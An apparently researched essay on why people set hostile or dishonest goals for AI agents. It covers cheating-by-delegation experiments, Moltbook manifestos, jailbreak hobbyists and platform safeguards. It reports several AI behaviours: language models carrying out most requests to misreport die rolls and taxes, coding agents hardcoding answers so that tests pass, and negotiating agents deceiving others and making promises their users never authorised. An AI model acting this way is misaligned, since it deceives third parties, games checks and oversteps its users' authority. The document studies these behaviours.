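People who worry about these numbers often say that a tiny share of a huge group is still a lot of people. Sceptics reply that most flagged requests are tests, fiction or false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a billion users and a filter flags requests from 1% of them in a year, which is ten million people. Even if the sceptics are right about 99% of those people, there are still 100,000 malicious users.

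The evidence for the sceptics' view is decent but patchy. Anthropic's retuned biology filter shows that most flags can be false alarms. Anthropic also believes that many of the staged-looking thefts were evaluations, which supports the point about tests. But those calls came through the API, where many of the testers were probably professionals checking a model's security, so they are weak evidence about what a person at home means by a hostile request. None of these studies measures how much flagged text was fiction, though it would be surprising if none was.

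The argument from scale also has a gap, because 100,000 people who want to do harm are much less dangerous if the agent doesn't help them. Nimmo wrote in October 2025 that bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new abilities from OpenAI's models. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who did the work of a team. Its examples are the worst it found, so most people who try will presumably achieve less. But apart from one case of copying, none of the examples involved Anthropic's most capable models.

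Whether the number or the share of harmful users matters more depends on what someone wants to decide. If 100,000 out of ten million users ask an agent to do something terrible, a company deciding whether its agent needs guardrails should focus on the 100,000, since even a few successful attacks could be disastrous. A journalist describing ordinary users should focus on the share, since 99 in every 100 make no such request.

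## Experiments on whether people ask machines to cheat for them

Experiments can test whether people behave worse with an agent than without one, and how many would cheat if an agent made it easy. Usage records show only what people chose to do with an agent. An experiment can offer many ordinary people the same temptation and change only how they hand the task over. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, September 2025) reports 13 such experiments, grouped into four studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

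The first two studies used short programs that the researchers had written, and the other two used language models that read an instruction and answered with numbers. None of these machines was an autonomous agent, so the experiments show much more about what people ask for when they delegate than about what an agent does over a long run.

### Ten rolls of a die

In the classic die-roll task, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and is paid more for a higher number. Researchers can't prove that any one report is a lie, but they can tell that a group cheated if its average is well above 3.5, which is about what honest reports would average.

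Köbis and colleagues used a version of the die-roll task that shows the roll on the participant's screen, which let them check every report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point reported. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so cheating could add at most 25 cents to what an honest participant earned.

The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported die rolls without using a machine. The second wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each face of the die, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to enter a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". The third chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one with only sixes.

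The fourth group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program turned the setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed rolls at random until they added up to it. A participant who turned the dial towards profit did not have to name a false number or choose which roll to falsify. Köbis and colleagues counted "maximize accuracy" as honest, "maximize profit" as full cheating, and the five settings between them as partial cheating.

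The second study repeated this with 801 people, but those offered a machine could report for themselves instead. About half used the machine, and the study's figures for the three machine groups cover only those who did.

| How people reported | Participants (study 1, study 2) | Honest | 95% confidence intervals (study 1, study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152, 205 | about 95% | 90–98%, 93–99% |
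| Rules for a machine | 142, 104 | about 75% | 67–81%, 67–84% |
| Examples for a machine | 150, 103 | about 50% | 43–60%, 37–58% |
| A goal on a dial | 153, 99 | 12–16% | 8–19%, 10–25% |

In the first study, 68% of those who used examples or the dial cheated at least a little, compared with 15% of those who reported for themselves or wrote rules. In the second study, the figures were 68% and 9%. The odds of cheating were 12.6 times as high in the first study and 20.1 times as high in the second. The first study is better evidence that the method affected cheating, because it assigned people to methods at random. In the second, the people who chose to delegate may already have been keener to cheat, though the two studies' results hardly differed.

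### Why a vague goal might make cheating easier

Most people dislike thinking of themselves as liars or looking like liars to others, which Köbis and colleagues call the moral cost of cheating. A person who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" feels nearly all of it, because their own instruction contains the lie. Someone who instead turns a dial towards profit gets the same money but can tell themselves that they only set a priority. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

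Honesty fell across the four groups as the instructions became less explicit, which fits this explanation. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the work, called it "well executed". She highlighted the same result, that people cheated more when they could nudge the machine without openly telling it to lie.

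Some other results fit less well. The researchers did not expect honesty to drop among people who wrote rules, since they had to spell out every false report, but it fell from 95% to 75%. Handing over the report seems to lower people's standards somewhat even when they cannot deny responsibility for the lie.

The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate in the second study when the method was vague, but about half did so regardless of the method offered. People used the cover that a vague method gave them, but there is little sign that they sought it out. Questions about guilt and other feelings at the end of each study showed no clear pattern either, so the explanation rests on people's behavior rather than on a direct measure of their feelings.

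The dial may also exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who clicked at random would have been honest 14% of the time, which is about what the studies found. Random clicking can't fully explain the results, because it would also have put only 14% of people on "maximize profit". The institute reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, which is at least a quarter of everyone who used it. But some of those who cheated partially may have left the dial near the middle without much thought.

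A participant could also reasonably take a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to choose that setting. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the dial still offered profit as an ordinary option. Auto-GPT's setup screens similarly offered "make money" as a default goal.

### Asking in plain language

People who use autonomous agents mostly type their goals, so the third study is closer to real use. Each of 390 people reported ten rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a chatbot, and wrote another for a human delegate, in random order. They then stated which number they had wanted the delegate to report for each roll, and Köbis and colleagues used these answers to sort the instructions.

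By that measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as for written rules and far below the 84 to 88% for the dial. Free text let participants be vague, and some were. One told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Most participants did not hint at cheating in this way.

Outside raters judged 40% of the instructions dishonest. Nearly all of the gap between their figure and the writers' own was in partial cheating, which raters saw in about 25% of instructions and writers admitted to in 10%. Some writers may have hinted at cheating without wanting to admit it. The raters may also have read too much into clumsy wording; GPT-4 classified 26% of the same instructions as dishonest, close to the writers' own figure.

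People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to. The comparison may understate a real difference, because each participant wrote both instructions within a few minutes and could easily have repeated themselves. All of them had also watched a short video that explained the task with examples of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions. The examples showed them that cheating was an option, so the 25% could be higher than it would have been without the video.

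The fourth study replaced the die-rolling task with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income or write instructions for a person or a machine to declare it. The Red Cross received 35% of whatever was declared, so cheating took money from a charity that most participants said they supported. On average, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. This difference is small but statistically significant, and raters who read the instructions could not detect it.

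Of the 1,390 tax instructions in the working paper by Köbis and colleagues, 1,083 (78%) were to declare income honestly, 162 to cheat partially and 145 to declare nothing. One of the blunter participants wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

The plain-language figures are a better guide to typed goals than the more striking 12 to 16% honesty on the dial. They still need careful interpretation, because the die-roll task offers no honest way to earn more, so anyone who asks for more profit is asking for a lie. An operator who tells an agent to increase their net worth may be thinking of an ordinary shop, which can earn more honestly. Outside the laboratory, a vague goal is therefore much weaker evidence that the person wanted something dishonest.

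Vague goals can still produce dishonest results. Köbis and colleagues give commercial examples, including a tool that offered to help consumers write reviews. It turned their general guidance into specific false claims, so a customer could get a fake review without making up any details. American regulators took action against the tool's seller.

### Human delegates and machines

People and machines differed more in how they responded to instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to 975 people, who each read four and reported rolls on the writers' behalf. They earned five cents for every roll that matched what the writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. When an instruction asked for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time.

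Whether an instruction was written for a person or a machine made little difference. The researchers gave each the instructions meant for the other, without telling either, and the gap between people and machines remained.

Suppose 1,000 people delegate the die-roll task and 140 of them ask for ten sixes, close to the share in the study. At these compliance rates, human delegates would produce about 59 fully dishonest reports and GPT-4 about 130, more than twice as many, even though the same number of people asked for them. Cheap machines could also lead people to delegate more often, which would increase the total further.

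In the tax game, human delegates declared no income for 26% of full-cheating requests, and machine delegates for 61%. The working paper's breakdown shows that machines were no less likely than people to refuse outright, since both made a fully honest declaration in 35% of cases. People cheated partially in 39% of cases and machines in 4%, so machines that didn't refuse nearly always cheated as fully as they were told to.

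In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a delegate by looking at past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Choosing an agent by its results makes it even easier to deny intending to cheat than giving it a vague goal does, because the person doesn't have to ask for anything improper. Choosing this way also takes very little effort when the records are laid out side by side, so it is weaker evidence of persistence than searching for a model that refuses less would be.

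### What it took to make the models refuse

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop four language models from cheating. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the full-cheating requests in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

The researchers wrote three warnings. The first was a general reminder that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity", which GPT-4 had distilled from the values that AI companies say their models follow. The second named the task and called inaccurate reports dishonest. The third forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They put each warning either at the end of the participant's instruction or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and users don't normally see.

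GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban came at the end of the participant's instruction. Across all four models, that ban cut the odds of compliance with requests to cheat by more than 99% in the die-roll task and by about 94% in the tax game. The models were generally less likely to cheat in the tax game, perhaps because tax evasion, unlike misreporting a die roll, is a familiar crime. Even so, the warning that called inaccurate reporting dishonest had no detectable effect on tax cheating when it was in the system prompt.

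This result is hard to apply when designing guardrails. A person who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it. A company could add one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to know in advance that the user was about to report die rolls or income. People ask agents for thousands of different things, and nobody can write a ban for each. A general appeal to honesty would be much easier to apply, but it was among the less effective options.

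The exact percentages are out of date. The researchers ran the guardrail tests on 16 January 2025, and the newest of the four models, Llama 3.3, had come out the month before. Several generations of models have since replaced all four. The findings about people should stay valid longer, especially those from the first two studies, which didn't use a language model.

### Newer models and follow-ups

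Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the experiments with people, or a rerun of the compliance tests with 2026 models. Later papers have mostly built on the findings without testing them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, accepts them and predicts that dishonesty will grow as more people delegate. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) also cites them, but its mathematical model assumes that delegating doesn't change how bad a person feels about cheating, whereas Köbis and colleagues think it does.

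An older experiment, reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), gives some reason not to generalise too far. In the game it used, group members had to give up some of their own money to avert a loss for everyone, and people who delegated their decisions to artificial agents were more generous towards the group. Delegation may help people stick to good intentions as well as hide bad ones, depending on what the task rewards.

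More recent research on how the machines behave has had mixed results. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models become more honest when they reason before answering, and more so the longer they reason. Many current models reason at length before answering, unlike the four that Köbis and colleagues tested, so they might refuse to cheat more often.

Coding experiments are less encouraging. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes tasks in which one of five tests contradicts the written instructions, so an agent can't pass them all honestly. An agent cheats if it makes the tests pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into the program. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports cheating in 1,700 of 2,640 attempts at coding tasks (64.4%) across 44 model versions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cheated every time. Reasoning at length doesn't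 guarantee honest work either. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons this way, cheated in 95% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for an earlier DeepSeek model that doesn't.

Nobody asked these agents to cheat, so the results don't show whether a 2026 model would obey a person who did. They do make it harder to assume that a vague goal is cover for cheating. The dishonesty in the die-roll task begins with the person, but an operator in the coding tasks could ask for working code in good faith and get code that cheats. An observer couldn't distinguish that operator from one who suspected the agent would cheat and preferred not to ask.

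*Trilemma* (2026) describes something similar with personal agents that each represent a different user in a shared task. All nine models sometimes deceived the other side, disclosed private information or made promises their users hadn't authorised, though nobody had told them to. The result was usually what the user wanted, and the agents' explanations sounded professional, so a user would have little reason to check how the agent got it. The paper doesn't present its rates as estimates for other settings. But a person whose agent lies to get them out of unpopular shifts could benefit for months without ever asking it to lie.

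*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests agents whose goals for a company conflict with the law, and reports a gap in their training for such conflicts. None of these studies of agents lets ordinary people decide what to ask for. The missing experiment would give volunteers a current agent with real tools and a task they could complete honestly or dishonestly, then compare what the volunteers typed, what they expected, and what the agent did.

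### Small stakes and paid participants

Only 25 cents was at stake, and it isn't obvious how people would behave if the sum were larger. More money makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the lie harder to dismiss as trivial. The participants faced no punishment, whereas a real taxpayer has to consider the risk of an audit, and an agent's logs might leave more evidence than a private conversation with an accountant.

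The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers aimed for samples that matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, which is better than testing only students. But people who do studies for small sums may be unusually attentive to small bonuses, and they may treat a button in a study as something they are supposed to press. The participants also knew that researchers had set up the task. People in other countries may not give the same answers.

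Some participants in the tax study may have been bots. To detect them, the researchers hid a line of white text on a white background, which only a program would see, telling readers to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream. Using this and other checks, they removed 41 probable bots. They removed another 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the tax. These exclusions made up 30% of the 993 participants recruited, so the study's percentages describe only people who understood a slightly confusing game.

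The 95% honesty rate among people who reported for themselves may also be higher than usual, because people tend to report more truthfully when the die is on a screen than when they roll it in private. If they had rolled in private, more people might have cheated without a machine, and delegating might have reduced honesty by less.

Other researchers have found that people who cheat in die-roll experiments are also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or mislead customers in everyday life. These are all minor offences, which suggests that the experiments are a reasonable guide to whether someone would use an agent to pad an expense claim. They are a much poorer guide to whether someone would use one for a serious crime, such as emptying a stranger's bank account.

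### Petty gain and destructive goals

The die-roll studies are the best causal evidence on misuse by ordinary people, because random assignment rules out the possibility that dishonest people preferred the dial. But Köbis and colleagues offered every participant a chance to cheat, explained how to take it, and paid those who cheated. Turning a dial also takes almost no effort, so the studies measure how easily people give in to temptation rather than demand for misuse, which involves making some effort to obtain the harm.

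After trying all three options in the plain-language studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do a similar task themselves next time than delegate it. If agents appealed to people mainly as a way to cheat without guilt, those who cheated should have wanted to keep using them.

None of these experiments gave anyone the chance to hurt a particular person, and none of the goals resembled ChaosGPT's. Most people recognise in themselves the motive of someone who slightly falsifies a report for a few cents, and nothing in these results suggests that the same person would ask for a death or a blackout if the interface let them ask vaguely enough. The proposed mechanism even works against openly destructive goals, because it depends on people being able to avoid stating what they want, which they can't do with a goal as explicit as "destroy humanity".

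The mechanism could apply to smaller harms against individuals, though nobody has tested this. An operator might tell an agent to get a bad review taken down and not ask whether it had threatened the reviewer. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to answer maintainers without asking the operator first, which gave the operator this kind of deniability, whether or not they wanted it.

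## Why people set hostile or absurd goals: interviews and posting patterns

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, an agent named "evil" had posted a text titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". The Standard quotes the line "the age of humans is a nightmare that we will end now". The technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of the manifesto and called it "terrifying", according to Futurism. By 2 February, Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* had reported both viral claims of an imminent machine uprising and experts' suspicions of a marketing hoax.

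The manifesto reads much like ChaosGPT's goals, but it doesn't show that any operator set such a goal. An operator may have told the agent to write it, or someone may have posted it without using a model. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a 404 Media investigation that found a hole in the site's security that let people post as any agent. The operator may also have written a rebellious character into the agent's SOUL.md and left the rest to the model. Or nobody may have asked for anything like it. Tech Brew (2026) argues that a network of bots would probably produce a text like this anyway, because people love stories about robots taking over and models learn from what people write.

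At least one person set a hostile goal to show that people were behind agents' hostile posts. The Daily Dot describes an X user who directed their own bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity" and posted screenshots of how they had done it.

Manifestos were also rarer than the alarm suggested. Li searched for terms such as "obsolete" and "superior to humans" and found them in 0.43% of posts made before a security breach closed the site on 31 January. That is probably too high, because one search term was "humans are", which also begins plenty of friendly sentences. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, had a model pick the main emotion in each post from the first 12 days. It picked anger for 63 posts, or 0.03%, and curiosity for 10.4%. The anger figure may undercount manifestos, since a calmly worded one wouldn't count as angry.

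### A test based on timing

Li tried to work out from posting times which accounts had a person behind their posts. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook starts up on a timer, reads the site, decides whether to post, and stops until the next round. Li gives the interval as four hours or more, while *Form Without Function* (2026) reproduces an instruction to check every 30 minutes. Either way, an agent should post at fairly regular intervals if left alone, and at uneven ones if its operator steps in with a request now and then.

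To measure this, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts (roughly, how far a typical gap is from the average) by the average gap. Li treats a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. An agent that leaves gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour, so its ratio is 0.25 and it looks autonomous. An agent that leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also has an average gap of 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.2 hours. Its ratio is 1.3, and it looks as if somebody asked for a few posts in one evening and none overnight.

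Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. These would include any account whose operator had an agent post one manifesto and then lost interest.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics: claims of consciousness, a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humanity, cryptocurrency promotion, a supposed secret language, and agents' talk of "my human". None began with a clearly autonomous account, but only three began with a clearly irregular one. Li couldn't classify the first accounts to post about "my human" or the secret language, and the first to post a manifesto against humanity had a ratio of 0.881, in the middle band.

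Li attributes the manifestos to people anyway, because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, the largest drop of the six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since all six fell, including "my human", which Li traces to topics that Moltbook suggested to agents. Operators may have tired of the joke and dropped the manifestos, which would fit Li's explanation. But agents also respond to what they read on the site, so an interruption in manifestos could have led to fewer new ones even if operators wanted the same things as before.

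### The shutdown as a check

Li's main check on the method also relies on the shutdown. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the irregular accounts. That is plausible, because an operator who was actively using an agent would notice the outage sooner than one who had left an agent to run on its own.

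Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the scheduled agents resumed first. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

A bigger problem is that the shutdown itself could make a regular account look irregular. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 20 times after it, a 44-hour gap would raise its ratio from zero to about 1.3, and a 68-hour gap would raise it to about 1.8. Li's rule would class it as human-influenced in both cases, though nobody had interfered with it. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If the gap stayed in, accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown, as many of those that returned within six hours probably did, would tend to look irregular. The gap may therefore account for some of the 87.7%.

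The share of accounts that seemed autonomous also depended on the period. Over windows of a few days, it ranged from 9.2% around the start of the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. Li did the study in under three weeks and acknowledges that errors may remain. It seems safe to conclude that many accounts did not simply post on a timer, but the exact split between people and machines is doubtful.

### What irregular timing can't prove

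Even a perfect measure of irregular timing wouldn't show that a person asked for a particular post. An agent that checks Moltbook on schedule may find nothing to respond to for a day and then post three times in a row. It may also run on a laptop that is open for only a couple of hours a day. If it posts four times in that period, half an hour apart, the gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 22.5 hours. The ratio of their standard deviation to their mean is about 1.6, even if the operator typed nothing to the agent. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity on Moltbook peaks during American and European business hours. They take this as a sign that people often triggered the posts, but people's laptops are also more likely to be open then.

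Regular timing doesn't rule out the operator as the source of a hostile goal either. An operator could describe a robot revolutionary in SOUL.md and get a new manifesto every four hours, with a ratio close to zero. Li's test would class that agent as autonomous, even though its operator chose the hostile goal deliberately.

Li acknowledges that timing also can't show why somebody stepped in, whether for malicious manipulation or for harmless testing, collaboration or art. One group of 118 posts, all from very irregular accounts, read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Accounts earn karma from upvotes, so whoever was behind these posts probably cared more about upvotes than about getting rid of humans.

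### What Moltbook's operators wanted

Moltbook lasted long enough for researchers to ask operators why they chose their goals. Meta bought it in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). That summer, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed 11 operators and surveyed 53 for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). They mainly wanted to know why most agents become repetitive while a few stay original, but they also asked the interviewees what they had initially wanted their agents to do.

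Curiosity was a common reason for joining, and all 11 interviewees described some wish to explore. The study's title comes from a man who deliberately gave his agent no narrow task. His approach was "Let's see what it wants when I'm not involved". Another had his agent discuss whether people could afford food, a subject he knew from volunteering, but called the project "really just purely an experiment". An artist gave his agent theology, slug biology and a religion he had made up, to see what would develop from them. He described the agent as something between a creative collaborator and an experiment, though someone who came across its posts might take them for a malfunction or a prank.

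Other operators had more practical aims. One wanted to promote his professional platform and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying", as long as the agent earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam. Another was considering using his agent as a brand ambassador, and a third wanted new angles on his investments. One had told his agent to oppose harmful content. Lai and colleagues report no hostile aims, though an operator who doesn't care what an agent says could easily not notice when it starts insulting someone.

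The survey let operators give up to two reasons for keeping their agents on Moltbook. About 53% chose experimenting, learning or research, and about 42% chose interacting or taking part in a community. These answers are hard to apply to hostile goals, because someone curious about how an agent will discuss philosophy and someone curious about whether it will call for a purge would both tick "experimenting".

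The respondents were also unusual. Lai and colleagues considered only agents that posted fairly regularly, had been active for at least four weeks, and had an owner traceable through an X account. For the survey, agents also had to be still active in June and have more distinctive posts than the median agent. The researchers invited 285 owners and got 53 usable responses. About two-thirds of the respondents adjusted their agents at least once a week, far more attention than many agents get. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight had backgrounds in technology. During recruitment, the researchers had told several of the interviewees that their agents stood out, which may have encouraged them to talk about originality.

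Lai and colleagues' requirement that accounts post regularly matters most for the manifestos. If Li is right that people stepped in by hand to produce them, many of those accounts would have posted too irregularly to be included. Anyone who posted a manifesto in January and left by February would be missing too. The study is decent evidence about people who kept an agent for months because they found it interesting, but it provides very little evidence about people who joined for a weekend to frighten others.

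### People who provoke AI for fun

An older study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), covers people more like those who deliberately ask for terrible things. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, it interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models produce output that the companies behind them wanted to prevent. The participants' jobs ranged from research scientist and game designer to inventory work at a cannabis farm.

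Most of the interviewees tested models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model would do something, then unintentionally spend an hour or two trying variations. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control. Some did this work for a living, and one said he hoped to be hired to do it. Many mentioned the attention they got online. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

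Some of their goals were part of a game in which players tried to get a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, recommend cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead, or describe how to turn the world into paperclips. One participant had challenged friends and family to play. These requests would look alarming in a log, but the game requires them, because there is no challenge in getting a model to say something it would say anyway.

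Because of these players, persistence is a weaker sign of malice than it first appears. Some curious people do stop when a model refuses, as Fall did when GPT-4 wouldn't act as his ruthless robot. Others keep rewording the request because they see it as a game and want to win. What a person does after succeeding may be a more useful sign. A player can post a screenshot and move on to asking about cannibalism, whereas someone who wants to make the drug will have questions about equipment.

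Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this is partly a matter of definition. They treat open sharing as part of the activity, so a person who got a drug recipe and quietly used it would fall outside their study. They first approached the people most active in public discussions, then asked them to suggest others. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews are good evidence that hostile requests can come from curiosity, fun or concern about AI, but they can't show what share do.

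### Why children attack robots

Children who attack robots are a more distant comparison, but researchers have been able to watch them as well as ask them why. In a shopping mall in Osaka, children surrounded a robot called Robovie II, called it names, kicked it and bent its joints. According to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, 35% of the children interviewed said they had done it for enjoyment, 22% out of curiosity, and 17% because they were following others. Elektor gives a total of 28 children, but the percentages fit the 23 who gave usable interviews, so they represent only eight, five and four children. About half of the 23 thought the robot could perceive their actions, so not all of them saw it as a mere object.

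These children were five to nine years old and may have been franker than adults would be. An adult who enjoyed scaring people with a manifesto can say they were curious, which sounds more respectable.

Other children seem to have a considerable influence on whether a child abuses a robot. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) analysed 12 hours of observations covering 522 children, and 40 hours that included 363 children who physically abused the robot. Children were more likely to approach the robot when others were already there, and more likely to hit it when another child did. The abuse tended to become more severe when others joined in or encouraged it. These findings are correlations, and rough children may go around together, but the findings fit what the children in Osaka said about following others.

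A robot's response can also affect how much people abuse it. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* describes a robot that hid when children abused it. When its makers shortened the hiding time from 14 seconds to 7, the abuse increased, because children treated the hiding as a reward. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left. This isn't enough to predict how adults behave online. Still, when a well-known investor calls a manifesto terrifying, people who wanted a reaction have good reason to post another manifesto.

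### Several motives in one person

A person who sets a hostile or absurd goal may have several reasons at once. The man whose agent discussed food prices was running an experiment on a subject he cared about, but he also wanted the agent to stand out and liked "attention and karma". In Lai and colleagues' survey, 74% of the operators who judged their agents by originality also judged them by something more practical, such as accuracy or how the audience responded. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues, who had performed improvised comedy, saw publishing the output and answering the people who reacted as part of the play.

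People can also act partly out of malice. Someone might wonder whether an agent would really send an insulting message to a former colleague, and also like the thought of the colleague reading it. If 100 such people, all mostly curious and slightly spiteful, gave a survey only their main reason, all 100 would answer "curiosity" and the results would show no malice.

Motives can also change during a run. A child who walks up to a robot to see what it does may start kicking it once other children join in. An operator who starts a test in good faith has to decide whether to continue when a stranger complains. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a "social experiment", let it continue. That may have been the original motive, but it doesn't explain the later decision.

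### Why people's own explanations flatter them

Curiosity is about the most respectable reason anyone can give for a hostile goal, and it is very hard to disprove. People with a worse reason are less likely to agree to an interview. Those who do agree usually know how things turned out, and someone whose agent hurt a stranger has more reason to remember the goal as a test than someone whose agent wrote a bad poem. They need not be lying, since people with several motives can truthfully mention only the best one.

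An explanation is easier to believe when it makes the speaker look slightly worse, as with the operator's remark that he hardly cared what his agent was posting. Choices that people made before anyone questioned them are also useful evidence. The X user whose bot planned to overthrow humanity published the method along with the result, which would be odd for someone who wanted the threat to be believed. Calling a run an experiment afterwards is much less convincing if the operator took no precautions at the time.

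### Curiosity can still do harm

People who honestly say they acted out of curiosity did not want to cause harm, but those affected may not care much about their motive. Inie and colleagues distinguish requests that affect only the person who makes them from requests that affect others. One participant saw no great problem with getting a private chatbot to say something rude if nobody else would see it. The participant considered it different to trick a social media bot into being rude to other people, because that was trolling them through the bot.

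Someone had shown the same participant a website that generated illustrated stories for children, and he explained a weakness in it to them. When that person tried exploiting the weakness, the site started producing pictures of beheadings. The participant doesn't describe any wish to upset children, but a child could have seen the pictures.

The risk to others is greater on Moltbook because other people's agents read the posts there and, as *When Agents Talk* notes, OpenClaw agents can run commands on their owners' machines. An operator who posts a harmful instruction to see whether any agent follows it is testing it on strangers' computers without their permission.

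Curious people could do serious damage long before AI agents existed. Inie and colleagues recall that in 1988 Robert Tappan Morris wrote a program small enough to fit on a floppy disk, "simply to see if it could be done", and brought down the early internet with it.

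## How platforms responded

Platforms usually can't tell why an operator set a hostile goal, so most of their measures apply equally to curious and malicious operators. Some measures take effect before the operator types anything. Others apply to the goal, a single action, the operator's account or the website where the agent posts.

### Before the goal

Auto-GPT's developers relied mainly on telling people to be careful. The user guide still marks continuous mode with a skull and a warning sign and calls it "potentially dangerous". The 2023 README, *Auto-GPT*, advertised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". It also made users "solely responsible for any decisions and actions taken" based on the program's output. Users agreed to cover the developers' losses, including lawyers' fees, from claims over how they used the program.

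The warning helps operators who haven't realised that the agent could run all night and produce a large bill, but it gives no new information to those who want an unattended agent. ChaosGPT's operator turned continuous mode on anyway. *Known use cases of continuous mode*, a section of Packt's book about Auto-GPT, recommends the mode for running the program as an assistant that reports or asks only when it needs input. The next section, *Safeguards and best practices*, advises turning on confirmation prompts for some commands. ChaosGPT's operator and the book's author were unusually keen, though, and nobody seems to have counted how many operators read the warning and kept the pauses.

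A disclaimer does even less to prevent harm, because it only settles whether the developer or the operator takes the blame. It also doesn't bind a stranger like Scott Shambaugh, who never agreed to it.

Sample goals are a gentler way to influence what users ask for. According to IBM, AgentGPT provided templates to help beginners frame effective goals. A developer who doesn't want thousands of agents trying to make money can easily show a holiday plan as the example instead. This might work on users who have no particular goal in mind, but ChaosGPT's operator already had five goals and typed them over the defaults.

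OpenAI once had a stronger check at this stage. Until October 2022, developers needed the company's approval for their applications, and until 9 November they had to register them, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). After that, OpenAI monitored use for violations instead. Auto-GPT came out less than five months later. The old review might have delayed it, but a reviewer would have seen a program for running businesses, not ChaosGPT's goals, which came from a user.

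### When the operator types the goal

A model can refuse a goal, or a separate filter can block the goal before the model answers. Both work best on openly hostile wording, like Fall's first prompt. Neither would have stopped MJ Rathbun, which started with bug fixes, and a sensible filter would not block "make paperclips".

AgentGPT was well placed to screen goals, because users typed them into a website that its founders ran. There seems to be no public record of any screening beyond the refusals of OpenAI's model. With Auto-GPT, only OpenAI could check the goals.

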